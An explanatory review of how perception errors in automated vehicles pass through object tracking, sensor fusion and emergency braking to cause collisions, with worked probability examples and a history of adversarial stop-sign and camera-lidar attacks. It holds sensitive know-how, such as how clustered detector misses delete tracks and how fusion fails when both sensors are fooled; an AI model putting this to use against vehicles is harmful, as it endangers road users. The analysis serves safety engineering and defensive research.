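# Do perception errors cause collisions? The effect of object tracking, sensor fusion and automatic emergency braking

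## From a missed object to a collision: the parts of a driving system

Automated driving software uses sensor data to estimate where the surrounding cars, people and signs are, then steers and brakes based on that estimate. Engineers call the part that produces the estimate perception. Perception can miss a cyclist for a tenth of a second or report an obstacle in an empty lane. Other software and hardware often keep such mistakes from causing harm, but sometimes the vehicle hits something. Anyone who builds or regulates these vehicles needs to know why only some mistakes lead to collisions. The question also matters in security research, where many papers since 2017 have shown how to make perception fail on purpose, but people still disagree about how much danger that creates.

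### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

Many driving systems are modular, meaning they are a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, found that this design is the most common in industry because engineers can debug it and add fixed safety rules more easily. Some newer systems use a single trained network instead.

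The open-source driving software Autoware has public documentation detailed enough to follow one pedestrian through such a chain. Suppose she steps into the lane 70 metres ahead of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under study), which is travelling at 50 km/h.

The sensors register the pedestrian first. A camera takes an image, a lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, and a radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. A detector then searches each frame (one image or one lidar sweep) and draws a box around anything that looks like an object. It gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, and discards boxes with low scores. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default lidar detector keeps objects that score at least 0.35, so a pedestrian who scores 0.34 does not appear in the output.

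This kind of detector processes each frame independently. The tracker matches new boxes to those from earlier frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. The running estimate for one object is called its track. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they create a track, and keep it for some frames after the detections stop. If the detector briefly misses the pedestrian, the tracker keeps her on its list of objects and uses her last known velocity to predict her position. Autoware's tracker publishes this list ten times a second, so it publishes roughly fifty lists in the five seconds or so that the car takes to cover the 70 metres to her.

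Sensor fusion combines camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate, and it can happen at several points in the chain. In Autoware 2.0.0, the tracker does much of it, accepting up to twelve streams of detections with separate settings for how much to trust each. An earlier design merged two streams before they reached the tracker. If one stream lost a frame, the merger produced no output for that frame, so one detector's gap could become a gap for the whole system even when the other detector had found the object.

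Prediction extrapolates the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a trajectory for the car, here one that slows or stops it, and the controller turns that trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, divides the work in much the same way. Once the commands are sent, the car's response depends on its brakes and tyres.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision, may still protect a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Whether it can depends on its data source. In ordinary cars, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the system first warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. The module described in Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* can take obstacles from the raw lidar points, from the objects that perception reports, or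 from both. With the raw points, it treats a large enough cluster in the car's path as an obstacle, regardless of the detector's output. With the reported objects alone, the pedestrian is missing from the AEB's data too. If the lidar itself is disabled, the detector and the point-based AEB fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two supposedly independent channels. A longer detection distance and harder braking give the module more room to prevent a crash, but according to the documentation they may also cause more unnecessary stops.

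### Four kinds of error

A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the detector fails to report a real object in a frame. If the detector kept missing a pedestrian in the car's path and nothing corrected the error, the car would continue at its planned speed and hit the pedestrian.

The perception system can also detect an object that does not exist, called a phantom object or false positive. The car then brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind may hit it. A phantom that persists can also keep the car stopped. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that make a car detect a stationary obstacle and stay where it is, blocking traffic.

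In a classification error, the detector puts the box in the right place but gives the object the wrong label. The harm depends on what the label controls. A car that mislabels a stop sign as a speed limit sign could drive straight through a junction. A pedestrian labelled as a traffic cone is still an obstacle, but the prediction module would have no basis for predicting that she will walk.

The remaining error is a wrong distance. If the estimate puts the pedestrian too far away, the car brakes late, and if it puts her too near, the car brakes earlier or harder than it needs to. Even a small error matters if it changes from frame to frame, because a system that calculates velocity from successive positions then gets the velocity wrong too. A half-metre change in the error between two frames a tenth of a second apart looks like movement at 5 metres per second, a good running pace, unless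 the software smooths it out.

Tracking and prediction can reduce all of these errors or make them worse. A tracker that keeps a briefly lost pedestrian on its list of objects will also keep a phantom there. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks based on 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) drew up rules for how errors travel through a vehicle's software. Under those rules, tracking can make an intermittent error continuous because a track bridges the gaps. Prediction can project a phantom car at medium range into the ego vehicle's path, so that the planner brakes hard for a conflict that was never going to occur.

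### Who is driving

The outcome of an error also depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and the US road safety regulator NHTSA explains them by who drives and who monitors. At Level 1 the system continuously helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, but the human remains fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

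AEB does not fit neatly on this scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) did not count emergency interventions as driving automation, because they are momentary and leave the driver's role unchanged. The 2021 edition notes that cars at any level may have such features, and that from Level 3 upwards crash avoidance is one of the driving system's functions.

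So the safeguards against hitting a pedestrian the system has missed depend on the vehicle. In a Level 2 car, the driver may see her and brake if they are watching the road. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, though it may have more sensors. A test result from one kind of vehicle is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Fooling a frame and fooling a car

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern, computed to make a neural network misread the object or scene where it appears. It changes what the camera records but not the vehicle's software.

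Most studies of such patches report component-level success, the share of frames in which the attack fools the detector or another single module. System-level success is the share of drives in which the attack causes the collision, traffic violation or needless stop that the attacker intended. Attacks with the same component-level success can differ in system-level success. A patch that hides a pedestrian in 60% of frames might hide her in many consecutive frames just before the car reaches her, or in scattered frames, where the tracker can easily fill the gaps.

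Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) say in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that a system-level test must include the rest of the driving software, from tracking to control, and the vehicle's physical properties, such as its braking distance and camera position. The test also needs a scenario that specifies the speed, the road layout, the position of the target object and what would count as harm.

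It also needs a closed loop. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, so a decision to brake changes nothing in the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's braking and steering change what it sees next. This feedback can help, since a car that slows down gains time to detect the object, but *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models, points out that it can also make errors cascade. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that also produce written reasoning. In its closed-loop tests, a deviation from an already unstable path sometimes masked one type of failure while introducing another, which could not have been predicted from open-loop error alone.

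Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the works they surveyed included a system-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. In the related field of drone security, every attack study had tested the whole system. The difference is partly due to the price of an automated test car, which was about $250,000.

### The dispute of 2017

By early 2017 researchers knew that a printed adversarial image could still fool a neural network when photographed, and many worried about road signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a moving car's camera captures a sign many times, from changing distances and angles, and a pattern that works at one distance tends to fail at another. In their laboratory test, one type of altered sign was detected 45% as often as unaltered prints at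 half a metre, but 96% as often at one and a half metres. They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In the one case they describe, it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a rolling majority vote over the frames would be enough for the control system to recognise the sign.

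The argument was good, but the experiment gave it weak support. The detector ran on two frames a second, a person drove the car, and nobody built the majority vote. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so an attack had few detections to suppress. The main weakness was that the patterns came from methods that weren't designed to work across changes of viewpoint.

The first reply came within about a week and addressed that last weakness. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post from the AI company OpenAI, agreed that standard adversarial images are fragile: enlarging one by 0.2% was enough to restore the correct label. But by taking many random scales and rotations into account in the computation, Athalye produced a picture of a cat that a network misread under all of them. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*,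 gave the full method. This work refuted the claim that changes of viewpoint must defeat an attack, but it did not involve road signs or cars.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their network read it as the intended wrong sign in 84.8% of the frames. They wrote that such patterns "could lead to severe consequences for autonomous driving systems". However, their network was a classifier, which labels an image already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same group's images and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both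 detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

That defence failed about two months later, in December, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) themselves fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, though only with large and obvious changes to the sign. Of three printed versions, the most extreme worked best, and the other two worked only occasionally. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with conspicuous patterns. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported that YOLO missed a stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames when a poster covered it, and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. An article on Robohub drew the familiar conclusion that a real autonomous vehicle would not see the sign, "possibly leading to a crash at an intersection".

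Shen and colleagues count the sceptical paper of July 2017 among early beliefs that later work overturned. Later work did overturn its claim about detectors, and a majority vote over frames in which the detector misses the sign 63.5% of the time would report no sign. But its larger point, that fooling the detector in one frame does not necessarily fool the car, was not overturned, because the 2018 experiments by Eykholt and colleagues did not test it. They covered distances up to 30 feet, about 9 metres, while Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 metres. A car at that speed can no longer stop at the sign once it enters the tested range, so the outcome depends on whether the detector found the sign earlier. Eykholt and colleagues left tests of real autonomous vehicles to future work.

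*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a different sceptical argument. Even without an attacker, stop signs blow over, go missing or are not detected, so designers must build cars that cope with a missed sign anyway, and a vandal could simply put a bag over one. This argument has some force for signs but much less for pedestrians, since no sensible design can treat an undetected person in the lane as a routine case.

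Six kinds of evidence can help answer the questions the 2017 exchange left open. Calculation shows how long an object must stay undetected to cause a collision, if the assumptions about the tracking rules and brakes are right. Recorded data show how a tracker handles real detections, but not how the car's response would have changed the scene. Simulation can include the effects of that response cheaply and repeatably, within the limits of its models. Tests on real vehicles avoid many of those limits but usually consist of few runs. Crash investigations can establish that a perception error contributed to a particular collision, but not how many similar errors caused no harm. Field data show how often crashes and false alarms happen in traffic, but seldom why they happen.

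## How long an object must stay undetected: tracking rules and stopping distance

How long a missed detection can last before it becomes dangerous depends on the tracker's rules for keeping or deleting objects and on the car's stopping distance. Simple arithmetic can account for both, as long as we keep its assumptions in mind.

### Predicting, then correcting

Most trackers in driving software estimate position and velocity with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, a deliberately simple tracker that uses one. The filter repeats two steps for each track in every frame.

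The tracker first predicts the object's current position by moving its last position by the estimated velocity multiplied by the time since the last frame. It also stores a variance for each estimate, which measures its uncertainty, and increases the variance with every prediction because the object may have turned or changed speed.

It then corrects the prediction with the new detection. For a single coordinate the update is:

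new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

K = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of detection)

Suppose the filter predicts a car at 40 metres with a variance of 1 m², and the detector puts it at 41 metres with a variance of 3 m². K is then 0.25, and the new estimate is 40.25 metres. The filter also corrects the velocity, since a car farther away than predicted was probably moving away faster. Engineers choose the variance of the detection when they tune the system. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a low value makes the filter follow the detections closely, while a high value keeps it near its own predictions. With a low value, a misplaced box can therefore pull a track away from its object.

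When no detection arrives, SORT skips the correction and uses the prediction alone, which stays accurate only while the object keeps moving as before. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second stops just as the detector loses her, the predicted position is off by 0.45 metres after 0.3 seconds and by 3 metres after two seconds.

### Matching detections to tracks

The tracker must match detections to tracks before it can correct anything. SORT calculates the overlap between each predicted box and each detected box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap, and SORT rejects any pair whose overlap is too small. The tracker in the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* documentation also sets limits on distance and size, which differ between pedestrians, cars and lorries.

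The tracker treats a detection that matches no existing track as a candidate for a new one. If no detection matches an existing track, that track has missed a frame, even if the detector found the object but placed it too far from the track's predicted position.

Long gaps between detections make matching harder. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) extends SORT to follow people who disappear behind others. The tracker measures the distance between a detection and a track in standard deviations. A track that has gone unseen for a while has a large uncertainty, so every detection seems close to it, and it can be matched to a detection that belongs to another track. The tracker therefore matches the most recently seen tracks first.

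### The two thresholds

Two thresholds determine which objects reach the planner. The tracker creates a track only after H consecutive detections (the confirmation threshold), which keeps out occasional false detections. It deletes a track after R consecutive missed frames (the retention limit), so an occasional miss does not remove a real object. The planner usually does not receive an object until it has been detected H times in a row. Autoware has an option to publish unconfirmed objects, but it is off by default.

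According to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), counting missed frames is the most common deletion rule in 3D trackers. *MUTR3D* (2022), a neural network tracker, similarly removes an object after five successive frames with a low score. The settings vary widely. The lidar tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) deletes a track after two missed frames, while Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to wait two seconds.

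| Tracker or rule | H (frames) | R (frames) | R in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT, in Bewley and colleagues | probation, length not stated | 1 | depends on camera |
| Extended SORT, in Wojke and colleagues | 3 | 30 | depends on camera |
| Lidar tracker, in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Apollo, in Wang and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 0.3 at 20 frames/s |
| Autoware.AI (an older Autoware), in Wang and colleagues | 3 | 5 | 0.25 at 20 frames/s |
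| A research tracker, in Wang and colleagues | 4 | 40 | 2.0 at 20 frames/s |
| Recommendation cited by Jia and colleagues, at 30 frames/s | 6 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Current Autoware, in Autoware Foundation documentation | not stated | set in seconds | 1.0 |

Bewley and colleagues chose R = 1 partly because they considered constant velocity a poor model of how people move, and partly because they aimed to link objects between neighbouring frames, not to recognise someone who reappears. Those reasons suit a video-tracking benchmark but not a car, where one missed frame would make the tracker drop the pedestrian ahead. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values of H and R than recommended, so 60 frames is near the upper end of what an attacker would face.

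### Never tracked, or tracked and lost

An object can be missing from the planner's list because the tracker never created a track for it or because the tracker deleted its track. The tracker creates a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. With H = 4, a detector that misses the object in every fourth frame will prevent a track from ever being created, but with R = 6 the same misses would never delete an existing track.

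If the detector misses each frame with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it misses R particular frames is q^R. Jia and colleagues made the much-quoted claim that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, which they also tested on recorded video. The figure comes from R = 60 at 30 frames a second, since 59 misses out of 60 is 98.3%. But if frames are independent, a miss rate of 98% erases the track in a given 60-frame window with a probability of only 0.98^60, or about 30%. The attacker can't rely on many more windows, because the car arrives within seconds. To reach 95% in one window, the miss rate would have to be 99.9%.

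A longer approach helps the attacker somewhat, because the 60 misses can start at any frame. For n frames, where n is between R and 2R, the chance of at least one complete run is:

q^R × [1 + (n − R)(1 − q)]

Over four seconds, or 120 frames, this gives 65% at a miss rate of 98%.

The order of the misses matters more than any of this. A detector that finds the object once every 60 frames never loses the track, even though it misses 98.3% of frames, while one that misses only half of the frames loses it if 60 of those misses are consecutive. So 98% is a fair description of how hard an attack is when the misses are scattered, but an attack can succeed with a lower miss rate if they are consecutive.

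### The distance in which perception still matters

A car at speed v covers a distance of v·t during the delay t between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes take hold. With a deceleration of a, it then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2. The total is:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

This is the minimum braking distance when a is the hardest braking available. Wang and colleagues call it d_min and use it as the near end of their "system-critical range". The far end, d_max, is the distance at which the detector first has some chance of finding the object. The time available for perception is (d_max − d_min)/v, and the number of frames is that time multiplied by the frame rate.

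The range can be empty. With YOLOv2, one of the four detectors measured, an unaltered stop sign produced no detections beyond 20 metres. A car at 35 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs slightly more than 20 metres to stop, so by this arithmetic it would detect the sign too late even without an attack.

A detection inside d_min comes too late to stop a car from crossing a stop line, but it can still reduce the harm to a pedestrian. A car travelling at 35 mph that starts to brake 10 metres before a pedestrian hits her at about 25 mph. The critical range therefore determines whether a collision happens but doesn't measure how severe it is.

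### A worked example

In this example, a car travels at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. The detector can first find the object at 45 metres, where Wang and colleagues began their measurements. The tracker uses Apollo's settings, H = 4 and R = 6. The brakes act at once and slow the car at 6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 15.6²/12, or 20.4 metres. The car therefore has 24.6 metres before it must brake, which it covers in 1.57 seconds. In that time the camera takes 31 frames, one every 0.78 metres.

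Let N(n) be the probability that n frames contain no run of H detections. It equals 1 while n is smaller than H, and 1 − (1 − q)^H when n equals H. After that, each further frame reduces it by the chance that a first run ends there:

N(n) = N(n − 1) − q(1 − q)^H × N(n − H − 1)

At a miss rate of 50%, N(31) is 0.35, so in about a third of approaches the tracker has not created a track by the last point at which the car could stop. At a miss rate of 90%, this happens in more than 99% of approaches.

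Now suppose a track already exists at 45 metres, for instance because the object was easier to see from farther away. The same formula, with misses and detections exchanged and R in place of H, gives the chance that the tracker deletes the track. At a miss rate of 50%, that chance is 20%. Four detections in a row sometimes restore a deleted track, so the object has no track at the last braking point in about 14% of approaches. At a miss rate of 90%, the tracker almost always deletes the track and almost never restores it.

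Gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², the value Wang and colleagues use for safe deceleration, lengthens the stopping distance to 36 metres and shrinks the critical range to 9 metres, or 11 frames.

| Miss rate | Braking | Frames available | No track created in time | Existing track gone at last braking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 m/s² | 31 | 35% | 14% |
| 90% | 6 m/s² | 31 | over 99% | over 99% |
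| 50% | 3.4 m/s² | 11 | 73% | 5% |
| 90% | 3.4 m/s² | 11 | over 99% | 80% |

Gentler braking must start farther from the object, which leaves the tracker fewer frames before braking begins. The tracker is therefore more likely to miss a new object, which needs four detections in a row, but less likely to lose an existing track. If the tracker has missed the object at 36 metres, a car that prefers to brake at 3.4 m/s² but can reach 6 m/s² in an emergency still has about 20 more frames to detect it before 20.4 metres.

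A half-second delay before braking adds 7.8 metres to the stopping distance and reduces the number of frames available to form a track to 21 at the harder braking rate. At a miss rate of 50%, this raises the chance that no track exists in time from 35% to 50%.

These figures assume that the car holds its speed until the last moment. A real planner would normally start slowing the car as soon as it had a track. If the track then vanished, the car would be moving more slowly and need less room to stop, unless it accelerated again. The example also assumes a constant miss rate, but real detectors usually miss more at long range.

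### Scattered misses and long gaps

The example's most doubtful assumption is that misses are independent from frame to frame. Successive frames show the same object in the same light from positions less than a metre apart, so whatever causes a miss in one frame will often cause a miss in the next.

Long gaps are much more common when misses cluster in time. If the detector misses the object in 50% of frames, and each frame is independent, the average gap lasts two frames. Only 3% of gaps then reach six frames, which is enough for Apollo's settings to delete the track. If the miss rate is still 50% but the detector switches between longer spells of finding and missing the object, with gaps that average 20 frames (one second), 77% of gaps reach six frames.

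In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated the risk for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their tracker ran at 10 frames a second and lost an object after 9 consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking was 0.48 seconds, beginning 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle while the car was accelerating. An interruption that long takes another 5 frames, so a crash required at least 14 misses. Their lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames in uncrowded scenes, and they raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At the higher rate, if misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more misses in the 55 frames of the approach is about 1 in 87,000.

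This calculation is cautious in one respect, since it counts 14 misses in any order. Requiring 14 in a row would reduce the chance to roughly 1 in 700 trillion. But Salay and colleagues say that treating misses as independent is reasonable for typical cars and wrong for unusual ones, because a detector that misses a strange-looking vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 10,000 were of that kind, those vehicles alone would create nearly nine times the calculated risk. The researchers also suggest that position errors due to rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, whereas errors due to a reflective car body persist for as long as the car is in view.

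An adversarial patch is more like the reflective car body than like the rain, because it stays on the object and its effect depends on distance and angle, which change gradually. Wang and colleagues partly allowed for this in their simulated drives towards stop signs by measuring a separate miss rate for each band of distance, mostly 5 metres wide. Within each band, however, they dropped detections at random. If the real misses were clustered, their method would understate how often an existing track disappears.

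Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the length of the gaps. They ran Apollo in a simulator, bypassed its perception and gave the planner a list of objects from which the car ahead repeatedly disappeared. They set the share of time the car was present and the average length of each spell. Collisions fell as the car was present more of the time, but the benefit levelled off at about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and when they were short Apollo could avoid a collision even if the car was absent most of the time. Because the gaps went straight to the planner, they correspond to lost tracks rather than single missed detections. A tracker in front of the planner would have filled many of the short gaps.

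Brief losses are more harmful when the object is crossing the road. SORT and the lidar tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* both give a new track a velocity of zero and need further detections to estimate the real one. In another simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues, the system detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate her velocity, did not predict that she would enter its path, and did not brake. In the earlier test, the car ahead was already in the lane, so its velocity mattered less.

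Restarting a track can delay braking even in simple car-following. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the lead car went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object once it was detected again. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision.

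### What a change to H or R costs

A longer retention limit keeps real objects tracked through more missed detections. Suppose R in the worked example rises from 6 to 20 frames, which at 20 frames a second matches Autoware's default of one second. At a miss rate of 90%, the tracker then deletes an existing track in 26% of approaches instead of over 99%. At R = 40 the track cannot disappear within the critical range, because the car crosses it in 31 frames. Some production cars also appear to store signs by location, which works like a very large R for objects that do not move. Neither approach helps with an object that never had a track.

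The same setting keeps a phantom's track on the planner's list for R frames after the last false detection. At R = 60 and 30 frames a second, that is two seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 31 metres. Wojke and colleagues ran both versions of SORT on the same detections from videos of pedestrians. Their version, with R = 30, missed fewer boxes than the original with R = 1 (56,668 against 63,245) but reported more false ones (12,852 against 8,698). They attributed most of the false ones to occasional detections on fixed parts of the scene, which the long retention limit tended to join into stable tracks. The two versions also matched detections differently, so R does not explain all of the difference in misses.

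Keeping an undetected object for even a few frames can reduce accuracy when objects move quickly across the image. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confidently detected object through at most two missed frames. In its pilot tests, limits of 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because old boxes stayed in places the objects had left.

A higher H has the reverse effect. If a detector falsely reports an object at the same place in 10% of frames, and these errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 100, and of four in a row 1 in 10,000. But real objects must meet the same requirement, and in the worked example with a miss rate of 50%, raising H from 4 to 6 increases the share of approaches without a track from 35% to 80%. Every real object also goes unreported for its first few frames, however good the detector is.

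Some trackers can confirm a track without consecutive detections. MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker*, part of a toolbox for designing driving software, requires M detections in N updates, for example three in five. At a miss rate of 50%, five frames contain at least three detections half of the time, but three in a row only a quarter of the time. In its documentation, MathWorks advises engineers to lower M when real objects fail to get tracks and to raise it when too many false detections are assigned to tracks. The toolbox deletes a track after P misses in the last R updates, so scattered misses can also delete a track if P is smaller than R.

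*Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* describes another variant, in which only confident detections can create a track but weak ones can maintain an existing track. An attack that lowers a pedestrian's detection score without removing her box could therefore prevent the tracker from creating a track but fail to delete an existing one.

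## Sensor fusion: when a second sensor corrects an error and when it does not

A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, but it cannot track an object that the detector never found. A second sensor may find that object, because conditions that impair one kind of sensor often do not affect another, as when darkness impairs a camera but not a radar. How much the second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' outputs and on how often both fail at the same time.

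### Four ways to combine sensors

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames and each report a phantom object somewhere ahead in 1% of frames, independently of each other. Under the most permissive rule, the car accepts an object if either sensor reports it. It then misses the pedestrian only when both sensors do, in 1% of frames (0.1 × 0.1), but it accepts a phantom in about 2% of frames. At 20 frames a second, that is about one phantom every 2.5 seconds, before the tracker removes the brief ones.

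The strictest rule accepts an object only if both sensors report it. This rule reduces phantom detections to 0.01% of frames, or about one every eight minutes, but the car now fails to detect the pedestrian whenever either sensor misses her, which happens in 19% of frames.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats missed objects as the main safety concern, on the grounds that needless braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. This argument favours the permissive rule, but it depends on drivers the car does not control.

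A third approach is to weigh the evidence from each sensor, as *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) does for roadside sensors using Dempster-Shafer theory. The method divides the belief assigned to each sensor's report between "the object exists", "it does not exist" and "unknown". Suppose a radar reports a pedestrian, with 0.8 on "exists" and 0.2 on "unknown", while a camera reports nothing. If a lorry blocks the camera's view, the missing report is weak evidence that nobody is there, so the camera might get 0.1 on "does not exist" and 0.9 on "unknown". The method multiplies the beliefs pair by pair, discards the contradictory pair (0.8 × 0.1) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The combined belief that the pedestrian exists is 0.72 ÷ 0.92, or 0.78. If the camera has a clear view, it might get 0.8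 on "does not exist" and 0.2 on "unknown", and the combined belief drops to 0.44.

Weighting can also leave the car dependent on one sensor. Suppose a system averages confidence scores with a weight of 0.7 for lidar and 0.3 for the camera, and accepts any object that scores above 0.5. An object detected only by the camera scores at most 0.3, so the system rejects it. If each sensor reports only whether it detected an object, this rule gives the same results as lidar alone.

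The fourth approach merges the sensors' data inside one neural network, before any sensor has produced its own list of objects. This may be more accurate, but fixed rules applied to finished detections are easier to debug and to combine with safety rules (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). Engineers cannot calculate the merged network's error rate from the error rates of the separate sensors, so *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) lists this approach among the designs that they can only test as a whole.

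The table shows the arithmetic for the other rules and for a majority rule with three sensors. The last column covers the case where each sensor's miss rate is still 10% but half of the misses have a common cause.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Phantoms, independent errors | Missed, half with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Any of two | 1% | 2% | 5.3% |
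| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 14.7% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| Weighted 0.7 to 0.3, yes-or-no reports | 10% | 1% | 10% |

### When both sensors fail together

The last column follows from a short formula. Let c be the share of frames in which a common cause, such as fog, blinds both sensors, and q the miss rate of each sensor in the remaining frames:

share of frames in which both miss = c + (1 − c) × q²

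With c at 5%, q must be about 5.3% to keep each sensor's total miss rate at 10%. Both sensors then miss the pedestrian in 5.3% of frames, about five times the rate for independent errors. Fog causes nearly all of these shared misses.

Common causes have a larger effect when failures are rare. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million. If only 1% of each sensor's failures have a common cause, they fail together about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often. Reducing the failures that only one sensor has would barely change that rate. Fog and glare also last for many frames, so they tend to cause detection gaps longer than a tracker's retention limit.

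Independent sensor errors would also make testing easier. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that testing a whole system directly against its safety target would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If the sensors were independent, engineers could test each one against a much easier target and multiply the results. The paper says that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, but also that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* says that redundancy helps only if errors are independent or weakly correlated, and suggests training networks to fail together less often.

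### Jamming one sensor of two

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, tested the simplest case, in which an attack affects only one of the two sensors. They simulated a car with AEB travelling at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind stationary vehicles. A transmitter ahead of the car jammed its radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when it had almost reached her, and hit her. When the system combined radar and camera detections, the car stopped in time.

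The simulation followed the error through to braking and collision, which few fusion studies do. It also shows an advantage of the permissive rule, which needed only one working sensor. But the comparison used only one jammer position and strength, and nothing interfered with the camera.

The researchers then varied the tracker's confirmation rule over a range of jammer positions and strengths. One version confirmed an object after 2 detections in 2 sensing periods, the other after 9 in 12. The 2-in-2 rule led to fewer crashes but sometimes made the vehicle brake too soon.

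Simple arithmetic accounts for both results. Suppose periods are independent and jamming cuts the chance of detection to 50% in each. Two detections in a row then occur within 12 periods 91% of the time, but at least nine detections in 12 occur only 7% of the time. For a phantom with a 10% chance of appearing in each period, the chance of two detections in a row is about 10%, and the chance of at least nine in 12 is about 1 in 6 million. Requiring nine detections is slow even without jamming. At ten periods a second, they take at least 0.9 seconds. A car at 25 km/h travels over 6 metres in that time, but needs only about 4 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

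### Attacks that reach both sensors

In 2021, Cao and colleagues deceived both a camera and a lidar, using objects whose altered shape made the two detectors miss them. Until then, many security researchers had regarded fusion as a general defence, because an attacker would have to deceive every sensor at once. In a simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards a traffic cone in its lane. It stopped for a normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so there was no detection for any fusion rule to combine.

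These runs were closed-loop, but the physical evidence is weaker because the researchers lost access to their test vehicle early on. They had used it only to make lidar recordings of a different object, a 75-centimetre cube. The lidar detector found a normal cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108.

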